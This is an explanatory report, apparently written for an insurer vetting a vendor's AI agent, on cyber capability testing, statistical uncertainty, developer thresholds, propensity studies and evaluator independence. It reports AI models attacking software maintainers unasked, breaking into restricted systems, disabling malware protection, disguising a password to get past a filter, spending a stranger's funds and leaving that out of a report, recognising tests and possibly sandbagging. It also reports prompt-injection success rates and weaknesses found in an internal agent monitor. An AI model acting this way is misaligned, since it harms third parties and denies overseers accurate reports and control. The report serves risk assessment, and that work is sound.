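A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The post also raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, though mainly about biological tests. Sandbagging could hardly have distorted a result of 12 successes in 12 runs, but it is a bigger worry when a strong model gets a surprisingly low score.

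### What ten attempts can and can't establish

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 30%, but its underlying rate is uncertain. If AISI ran the same model ten more times, it might well see one success or five. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with a result, which for 3 in 10 is about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate below 7% would succeed three or more times in fewer than one in 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model with a true rate above 65% would succeed three or fewer times just as rarely.

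The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other results.

| Range | Model | Reported | Runs finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
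| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, one checkpoint would have had at least three more successes than the other about 37% of the time. Based on the two success rates alone, the improvement could easily be luck. AISI had a further reason to think it was real, because the newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower.

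The Zero Energy results come from similar numbers of runs but leave much less doubt. Even over a dozen runs, a model that succeeds every time is clearly better at the task than one that fails every time. A single success is enough to show that a model can finish a range at all.

Showing that a model can't do a task takes far more evidence than showing that it can. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all ten attempts. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. With *p* at 31%, that is about 2.4%. So ten failures are compatible with a model that would succeed almost a third of the time.

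To support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, the developer needs enough runs without a success that a model with a 1% rate would probably have succeeded at least once. The chance that such a model fails *n* times in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about 300 runs. The stricter 2.5% standard used for the intervals in the table requires about 370. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost around $50,000. A leading developer can afford that, but few tests of this kind include nearly that many runs.

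More runs only reduce the uncertainty due to chance. They don't make the simulated network more like the plumbing firm's or correct for a small token budget or a poor scaffold. A thousand failed runs with too few tokens would produce a very narrow confidence interval around a success rate that is too low. The average number of steps completed is a useful check, because a model that fails every run but reaches step 30 of 32 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 5.

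### How developers turn scores into thresholds

Developers publish frameworks that set out what level of capability calls for extra precautions. According to the Forum's report, their cyber thresholds mostly rest on two concerns. The first, which developers call uplift, is that a model might help someone with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack. The second is that a model might carry out an attack from start to finish on its own.

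OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in practice. A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at Critical.

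The Forum's report gives Anthropic's threshold as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyber attacks. Anthropic rewrote its framework later that month, so an insurer whose agent runs on Claude should ask for the current wording. Google DeepMind's threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Meta's first cyber outcome is closer to something a tester could check directly. It is the automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network protected according to best practice.

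Companies define the same label differently. A model can reach Microsoft's "Critical" level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful help to find and exploit major vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's Critical level is about what the model can do without a human. If the software firm tells the insurer that its model is "below Critical", the insurer needs to know which company's scale the firm is using.

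No formula converts a test score into a level. The Forum recommends that developers weigh several tests together with other evidence, but says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Important words in the definitions are also vague, and members have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant" or what security "best practice" requires.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI found the model broke into a hardened network every time, and that AISI's researchers concluded that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The findings can both be true because the two organisations tested the model on different targets. A buyer told only that a model "failed against hardened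 targets" would need to ask what the targets were and how well they were protected.

Crossing a threshold usually leads to more testing, more safeguards or limits on who can use the model, but the developer may still release it. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers it had approved for security work. It has released GPT-6.2 Astra more widely, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. It also made GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The insurer's agent could therefore be running on a model at its developer's highest cyber level. The insurer should ask the software firm which of these safeguards apply to its account, and whether a less capable model could do the job.

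These frameworks are less reassuring when a vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's developer can't monitor how the vendor uses it, and anyone with a copy, including the vendor, can retrain it to refuse less. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. A vendor that uses an open-weight model should be able to point to a test of that model, such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3, and explain which safeguards it has added.

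### When a result goes out of date

A result can go out of date even if the product name stays the same. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview produced stronger results than the earlier one, and AISI concludes that capability can jump notably without a new release. Further training can also improve capability. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber, which started as GPT-6 Astra, outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

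A software firm that retrains a model to handle insurance claims is unlikely to make it better at hacking. But retraining can weaken the model's refusals, so the safeguard tests may need repeating even if the capability tests don't. New tools can also matter, because an agent that can run code can apply skills that were of little use when it could only look up policies.

Old test results are a problem mainly because vendors replace their models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If the software firm tested its agent last year and has since moved to a newer model, the old result is a poor guide to what the new model can do. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from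 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Questions on testing

The insurer can put the following questions to the software firm.

| Question | A sufficient answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model version does the agent run on, and is it the one the testers used? | The exact version, the date of the test and any differences between the two | "A leading model from a trusted developer" |
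| Which offensive tests did it take? | The name and difficulty of each test, including at least one range or work on real software | "Extensive red teaming", a knowledge score, or a penetration test of the vendor's own systems |
| How much effort did the testers make? | The tools, the token limit per attempt, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | "Industry-standard methods" |
| Were the safeguards on or off? | Separate results for each | A refusal rate alone |
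| How many runs were there? | Attempts and successes for each test, with average progress on the runs that failed | "The model could not complete the exercise" |
| Which threshold did the developer apply, and what followed? | The wording of the threshold, the developer's decision and the safeguards it added | "Within acceptable limits" |
| What triggers a new test? | A list that covers new versions, further training, new tools and changed safeguards, with a maximum age for results | "We test regularly" |

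A vendor can answer these questions without a laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on the tests that informed its Critical cyber assessment and another on safeguards. A software firm that uses one of those models could give the insurer the exact version name and point it to the relevant pages. The firm would then have to explain what it has changed, because the developer's card can't cover the firm's own retraining or added tools.

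Some questions may have no good answer, especially if the model comes from a small developer. A plain statement that nobody has tested this version for offensive capability is then more useful to the insurer than a vague assurance. The insurer can assume the model is about as capable as others of similar size and age, and restrict the agent's logins and outside connections accordingly. It can also ask the software firm to switch to a model with published results. If the firm says its model poses no cyber risk because it failed an offensive capability test, the insurer should ask how many times the testers ran the test and how large a budget they allowed.

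## From what a model can do to what a product does

On a cyber range, testers tell a model to attack and usually switch off its safeguards. The insurer is buying an agent that answers policyholders, with safeguards on and no instruction to attack anyone. That agent's behavior depends on the model's capability, the system's propensity (how often it takes an action nobody asked for in a given setting), and safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits on or around the model).

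Suppose the agent tries to book a plumber and the plumber's website returns an error. The model's capability determines whether the agent could get into the booking system some other way. Its propensity determines how likely it is to try, and the safeguards determine whether anything stops it.

A result on one of these doesn't settle the others. GPT-5.5 can take over the simulated company network in The Last Ones, yet when AISI tested how often models launch attacks nobody asked for, it never got as far as delivering one. The insurer also can't learn much about propensity from a high refusal rate. A model that refuses almost every request for attack code could still launch an attack while finding a policyholder a plumber, because that request is harmless and gives it no reason to refuse.

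### The vendor's case for skipping the tests

A software firm may say that offensive testing is irrelevant because its product answers customer queries and nobody built it to attack anything. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. The product only answers customer queries.
2. Nobody built it to attack anything.
3. A system that nobody built or told to attack will not attack.
4. Offensive testing is useful only for systems that might attack of their own accord.
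5. So offensive testing is irrelevant to this product.

"Only answers customer queries" describes the product's purpose, but the insurer's agent also looks up policies, opens claims and books plumbers on other companies' websites. If it could only send text to a person, the vendor would be close to right, because the agent would have no tool to attack with. The insurer can use the list of tools and logins to check what the agent can do.

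The two models that broke into AISI's hardest range are general-purpose ones, as Help Net Security points out, and a software firm could put a model like that behind a customer-service agent. Probably nobody built the agent to attack anything, but the firm didn't build the model either. The firm's choice of instructions and tools doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

The weakest step is the assumption that an agent won't attack unless someone tells it to. OpenAI doesn't claim this, though it would benefit if customers believed it. Its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra covers both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model "even in the absence of a malicious user". OpenAI says such actions are a risk in its released products as well as in its own research.

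### How often models attack unasked

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI test that gave the model hacking challenges in 100 scenarios, with five runs of each. The instructions listed the networks it could attack. The internet wasn't on the list, but internet access appeared to be available. Most runs opened with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other AI models simulated the tools and websites, so nothing reached a real system. The researchers switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block offensive activity.

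They then counted how often the model tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target uses. The software's maintainers had nothing to do with the exercise, and nobody had suggested attacking them. Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, got as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs hit their time limit while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

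The insurer can't read 29.2% as the chance that its own agent will attack someone. In every run the model had a hacking task and hacking tools, and the researchers wrote the scenarios to draw out this behaviour. They think OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. Astra also often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave that as a reason to attack. If it attacked because it had identified a simulation, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But it was unreliable at telling whether things were simulated, and called one file fingerprint fake because it had miscounted the 64 characters as 63.

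AISI's incident in July, which it reported in August, adds a little evidence from the live internet. Agents went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs. Going by AISI's figures, nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and AISI considers this a possible contributing cause.

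In November, AISI published results for eight models on its simulated test, again with the classifiers off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also looked at the models' written reasoning to see why they sometimes held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
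| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because low propensity can partly reflect low capability and so may not last. A model that gives up because it can't open an email account might carry on if it were more skilled, or if the account were easier to get.

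The low figures for the newer Claude models have a different weakness. Those models often suspected that they were being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting the test.

OpenAI's testing puts its two models in the opposite order. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both sets of results can be correct because they come from different settings. AISI's own figure for Astra was only about 12% in an earlier version of its test. A vendor that quotes a single propensity figure should therefore describe the setting it came from.

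Asking an agent what it would do is not a substitute for testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding to Mythos 5's notes more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked the model about an attack, it increasingly said that attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed. After they added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

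### Agents doing office work

Agents have caused trouble on tasks other than hacking challenges. This matters to the software firm, which could fairly object that nobody will set its agent such a challenge. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian healthcare database while doing research. SecurityWeek mentions another OpenAI model that ran out of funds on a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

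Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment closer to the insurer's situation. Irregular built a network for a fictional business and gave AI agents routine jobs on it. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or attacks.

In the first of three scenarios, a supervising agent asked a second agent to look up a fact in the company's internal documents. The only document containing it was restricted, and the second agent reported that it couldn't get access. The supervisor's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", and it kept pushing until the second agent broke into the document system. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, although the information the user had requested was restricted.

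The other two scenarios started with a malicious request. In one, an attacker asked an agent to save a file to a backup server, and the agent turned off the server's malware protection to finish the job. In the other, a user demanded a social media post containing login details and claimed that management had approved it. After a filter blocked the post, the two agents writing it sometimes found ways to disguise the password.

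Irregular says the agents refused to publish the password in most runs, and that the backup agent was likely to stop when the protection software blocked the file, but it gives no counts. It describes the models only as public ones from leading developers. The experiment is good evidence that this behaviour can happen, but it doesn't show how often. Irregular also sells tests of this kind and has worked with leading AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in buyers taking the risk seriously. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular praises OpenAI's commitment to testing.

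The experiment is still useful for finding weak points in a product. Irregular lists several things that seemed to contribute: tools that let an agent run any code, instructions to overcome obstacles, error messages that point to a workaround, and agents that push each other to keep trying. Some of these are common in commercial products. A customer-service agent told to resolve every query without bothering staff is under a mild version of the same pressure.

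AISI's agents could run any command on a machine full of hacking tools, and Irregular's research and backup agents could also run commands. Neither AISI nor Irregular tested an agent that combined a short list of tools, limits enforced outside the model and the developer's full safeguards. The insurer therefore can't use these results to determine whether a more restricted product would misbehave, or how often.

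But restricting the tools wouldn't have prevented everything. The disguised password left the company through the tool for submitting posts, which the agents had permission to use. The insurer's agent writes to policyholders all day, and a dishonest one could make a similar demand.

### What is left of the vendor's argument

Even a product that never attacked on its own would need some offensive testing, because an outsider might take control of it by prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in an email. Gooding reports that the testing company Gray Swan estimated a success rate of 8.5% for such attacks on GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Once an attacker is directing the agent, the model's own propensity to attack matters much less, and the damage depends on the agent's capability and permissions.

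The vendor has a point about ordinary customer conversations. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while someone is chatting with it. He thinks the risk rises sharply when someone gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, according to SecurityWeek. Irregular cites a coding agent in real use that met a password barrier and found another way to gain full control of a machine, but its source is a Reddit post.

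A software firm could make a better case by showing that its agent has only short conversations, can use only four named tools and can't connect to anything else. The model would then have few ways to use its hacking skill. The insurer can check each of those claims, but it learns very little from the firm's original intentions.

### When the vendor wraps, retrains or updates the model

The instructions, tools and program that a vendor puts around a model (the wrapper) can change its behaviour a lot. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most, Souly and colleagues added one line to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, but a ban enforced only by instructions still failed in about one run in twelve.

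A wrapper can also make things worse. In the same ten scenarios, before the researchers added that line, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to reply, so a standard program sent a message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs. The insurer needs to know what reply its agent will get if it asks for approval out of hours.

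The wrapper affects capability too. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a general reasoning test, and 99% after the testers changed the software connecting it to the test. Cyber scores also depend on the wrapper, so a developer's result with a simple one may understate what a vendor's more elaborate product could do.

Some vendors also fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples, so the product runs on a different model from the one the developer tested. Training that rewards the model for closing every case might make it more persistent when something blocks it, as well as weakening its refusals. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favoured finishing the task contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, though they describe their evidence as indirect.

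An update to the underlying model can change a product without any work by the vendor. Security chief Brian Blakley warns in Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* that the model can start reasoning differently while the product's interface and even its version number stay the same. He knows of no incident at his company caused by such a silent update, but says that may only mean the company wasn't measuring the right thing.

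AISI's figures give a sense of how much could change when a vendor switches models. In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, while GPT-6 Astra tried to in 32% of runs. Switching from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would have cut the rate from 60% to 0.3%.

The tests that need repeating depend on what has changed.

| Change | What it may affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions or automatic replies | How the agent reacts to obstacles and refusals | Propensity tests on the whole product |
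| New tools or wider logins | What the agent can reach, and which skills it can use | Access limits, prompt injection and propensity; capability too if the agent can now run code |
| Fine-tuning | Refusals and persistence, and sometimes skill | Refusals, prompt injection and propensity; capability too if the training involved code or security |
| New model version | Potentially everything | All of them, though the developer may already have tested capability |
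| New filters or monitoring | Which actions go through | Safeguard tests, with the rest of the product unchanged |

The insurer can do some of this itself. Blakley's team keeps a set of test scenarios and checks the product's answers against earlier ones for changes in recommended actions, data handling and permissions. The insurer could keep a few dozen of its own, including a request for a policy file that the agent shouldn't open and a booking page that always fails. It should run them on a copy of the product that can't reach real systems. A few dozen runs won't rule out rare failures, but they could reveal a big change after an update.

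### Questions on the product

The insurer should ask whether anyone has tested this model version with the vendor's own instructions, tools and safeguards. If so, the vendor should give the date of the test, the obstacles the testers set for the agent and the number of runs in which it exceeded its limits. An answer such as "Our model developer carries out extensive safety testing" is insufficient because it includes none of these details. If the vendor has only the developer's results, it should say so.

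Even the developer may have tested something different from what it sells. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards. Developers also revise their documents. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and by the end of the month it had corrected some health-related scores and added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The vendor should give the date of the card it relies on, and could supply a similar appendix for its own product.

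The insurer needs to know which tools and permissions the agent had during the test and which it has now. If the testers gave it only a lookup tool, but the product can also send emails and open claims, the result covers only part of the product. In a good answer, the vendor lists both sets of tools and permissions, says whether the agent can run code, and explains which limits hold even if the model ignores its instructions. If the vendor says only that "the agent has appropriate access," the insurer still doesn't know what would happen if the agent tried something else.

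The vendor should also list the safeguards that are active for this buyer. OpenAI says in its card that it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools. But Gooding, drawing on the same card, reports that coverage varies by interface and that the monitoring can lag behind the agent, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. A link to the developer's general safety page isn't enough, because the insurer uses the model through the software firm's account. It needs to know which safeguards cover that account, whether each one blocks an action or only flags it, and who receives the alert.

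The insurer needs enough notice to run its own tests before the vendor changes the model. In a sufficient answer, the vendor gives the notice period in days, promises to name the new version and agrees to let the insurer try it before the switch. The vendor also says whether it can pin the model, which means staying on a fixed version, and for how long. "We continuously improve our service" is insufficient because it could describe replacing the whole model overnight.

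Pinning isn't always the safer choice. A buyer that had insisted on staying with Mythos 5 would have missed what looks like a large improvement in Mythos 5.1. The vendor may also need to install an urgent safety fix without waiting. It should then tell the insurer straight afterwards what it changed and which tests it has repeated. If the developer can change the model without telling the vendor, the vendor should say it can't promise advance notice, and the insurer should run its test scenarios on a regular schedule.

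## How far a vendor's own test evidence can be trusted

When the insurer asks how the software firm's agent has been tested, the firm may reply with a yes on a questionnaire, a marketing summary, the model's system card, a paid evaluator's report, a government institute's result or a certificate. To judge any of these, the insurer needs to know who chose the tests, who paid for them, who could see the raw records of each run and who could publish the result. A company that controls all four can leave out its worst results without writing anything false.

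The table ranks the evidence by how much it usually reveals about offensive capability, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | Who chose the tests | Who paid | Who can see the raw records | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on a questionnaire | The vendor, if there were any tests | The vendor | The vendor, if it kept any | The vendor, usually to the buyer alone |
| Marketing summary | The vendor, which also picks the results to show | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
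| Certificate | The body that wrote the standard | Usually the vendor | The auditor, within the scope of the audit | The vendor, which decides who gets the full report |
| System card | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Paid evaluator's report | The evaluator and the developer, by agreement | The developer | The developer; the evaluator may have only its own runs | Depends on the contract, often after the developer's review |
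| Government institute's result | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute, for its own runs | The institute, though sometimes the developer gives the only public account |

The ranking is a rule of thumb. A system card that lists the number of attempts, the budgets and the success rates is stronger evidence than a one-page letter in which an evaluator reports no cause for concern. A certificate ranks low because, like a SOC 2 report, it may cover only the vendor's own controls.

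The insurer will probably have to rely on system cards for most models. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that developers still do much of the testing in-house.

### What vendors write about themselves

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI vendors describe their products to public bodies in the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The coalition mainly checks that a completed form has no gaps and leaves each government to judge the answers.

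The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies, and collected 39 completed forms. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive), using a published scheme from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare their products. Another vendor answered the performance question with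 the time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful but doesn't show how the product fails.

These answers can be explained without assuming dishonesty. Vendors expected the forms to reach their competitors through the coalition's public register or freedom-of-information requests, and one called its methods "our edge". Many also built their products on another company's model and didn't have the information they were asked for. The software firm is in the same position if the developer has never shown it any offensive test results.

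The forms in the study dealt with performance and governance in general, so the study is only indirect evidence of how vendors would answer questions about offensive testing. The vendors interviewed were also small, with at most 200 staff. Unlike the governments, a private buyer can offer to keep the answers confidential. The insurer should make that offer, though it won't help if the software firm has nothing to disclose.

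Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating a completed form as the start of a conversation and combining it with independent audits, trials or system testing. If the software firm answers yes to "Do you test for cyber risk?", the insurer should ask for the results.

### What an outside tester adds

A system card often includes work by outside testers, but the developer decides how much of it to publish. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three independent laboratories as testers of its o3 model in a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It said it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI has also listed offensive cybersecurity among the areas that outsiders assessed for GPT-5. If a card cites an outside tester, the insurer should also look for the tester's own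 report.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment: confirmatory assessments, in which the outsider reviews or repeats the developer's own tests, and robustness assessments, in which the outsider checks the developer's work using its own methods. A confirmatory assessment may catch a mistake in how the developer ran a test, but a developer that chose only easy tests could still pass.

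An evaluator can depend on a developer even without being paid. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. METR was assessing whether the model could speed up AI research, so a vendor can't answer a question about hacking by citing this assessment.

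Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they usually need its cooperation. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two previously unknown flaws that CAISI found, which in some circumstances would have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

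The centre's work shows why it is valuable for a government to test a finished product. But, like a penetration test, it measured how well the product resisted attack, so it is not evidence of offensive capability.

Independence also doesn't make a test more realistic. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents. A model that recognises the test can also mislead an outside tester. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may do this more consistently than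 researchers realise.

### Evaluators inside the developer's offices

Most outside evaluators have much the same access to a model as a customer, and never see how the developer uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's offices. They could then inspect internal systems and documents and interview staff.

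Two short pilots took place in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The researchers couldn't query the model involved or look directly at data on OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

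Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models. A developer that refused an evaluator's request for information would have to give a specific reason. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details from it, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluators would say whether a removal mattered to their conclusions.

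Developers have reasons to hesitate about hosting evaluators on site, who may see trade secrets or uncover something that creates legal trouble, and who take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, restricting what they can take away and limiting where they can work next. They also point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already have inspectors on site. This is only a partial precedent, because many of those inspectors have legal powers, while an embedded evaluator has only the access the developer agrees to.

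These assessments would help the insurer judge whether the developer's own agents might escape, and whether the developer would notice, more than how well a model can hack, because none of the three areas is offensive capability.

### The terms OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and their terms vary a good deal. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it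 or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire will help find and fix problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

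OpenAI describes the four evaluators' access as deep. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers, depending on the assessment. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the choice of evaluators, also concludes that they get far less access than an employee. He notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

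The insurer could still learn a lot from a report with restrictions like Apollo's, because the evaluators can say what they could not check. It would learn much less if the developer could remove evidence from the report without leaving any sign.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture has raised a different concern. On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

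On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence. An evaluator shouldn't belong to or take direction from a leading AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings (The Straits Times, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide reports that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025.

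Anthropic's case for Accenture is that Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice, which is relevant to a buyer like the insurer. Anthropic also says the work is too urgent to wait for better funding arrangements, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money. A report that frightened customers away from Claude could cost both companies money, though Accenture's other business doesn't prove that it will soften its findings. If the software firm relies on Accenture's work, the insurer should ask whether Accenture can publish without Anthropic's consent.

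METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing a role for METR that METR itself would fund. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for a pooled fund that the Frontier Model Forum would start and the leading developers would pay for. Such a fund would at least weaken the link between an evaluator and the company it assesses.

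### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, developed with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Independent auditors check whether a vendor meets it, and insurers have begun to offer cover based on it, according to a column in the Observer. The columnist expects this to work as it did in cyber insurance, where customers installed multi-factor authentication after insurers made it a condition of cover, but also warns that companies have reasons to settle for weak standards.

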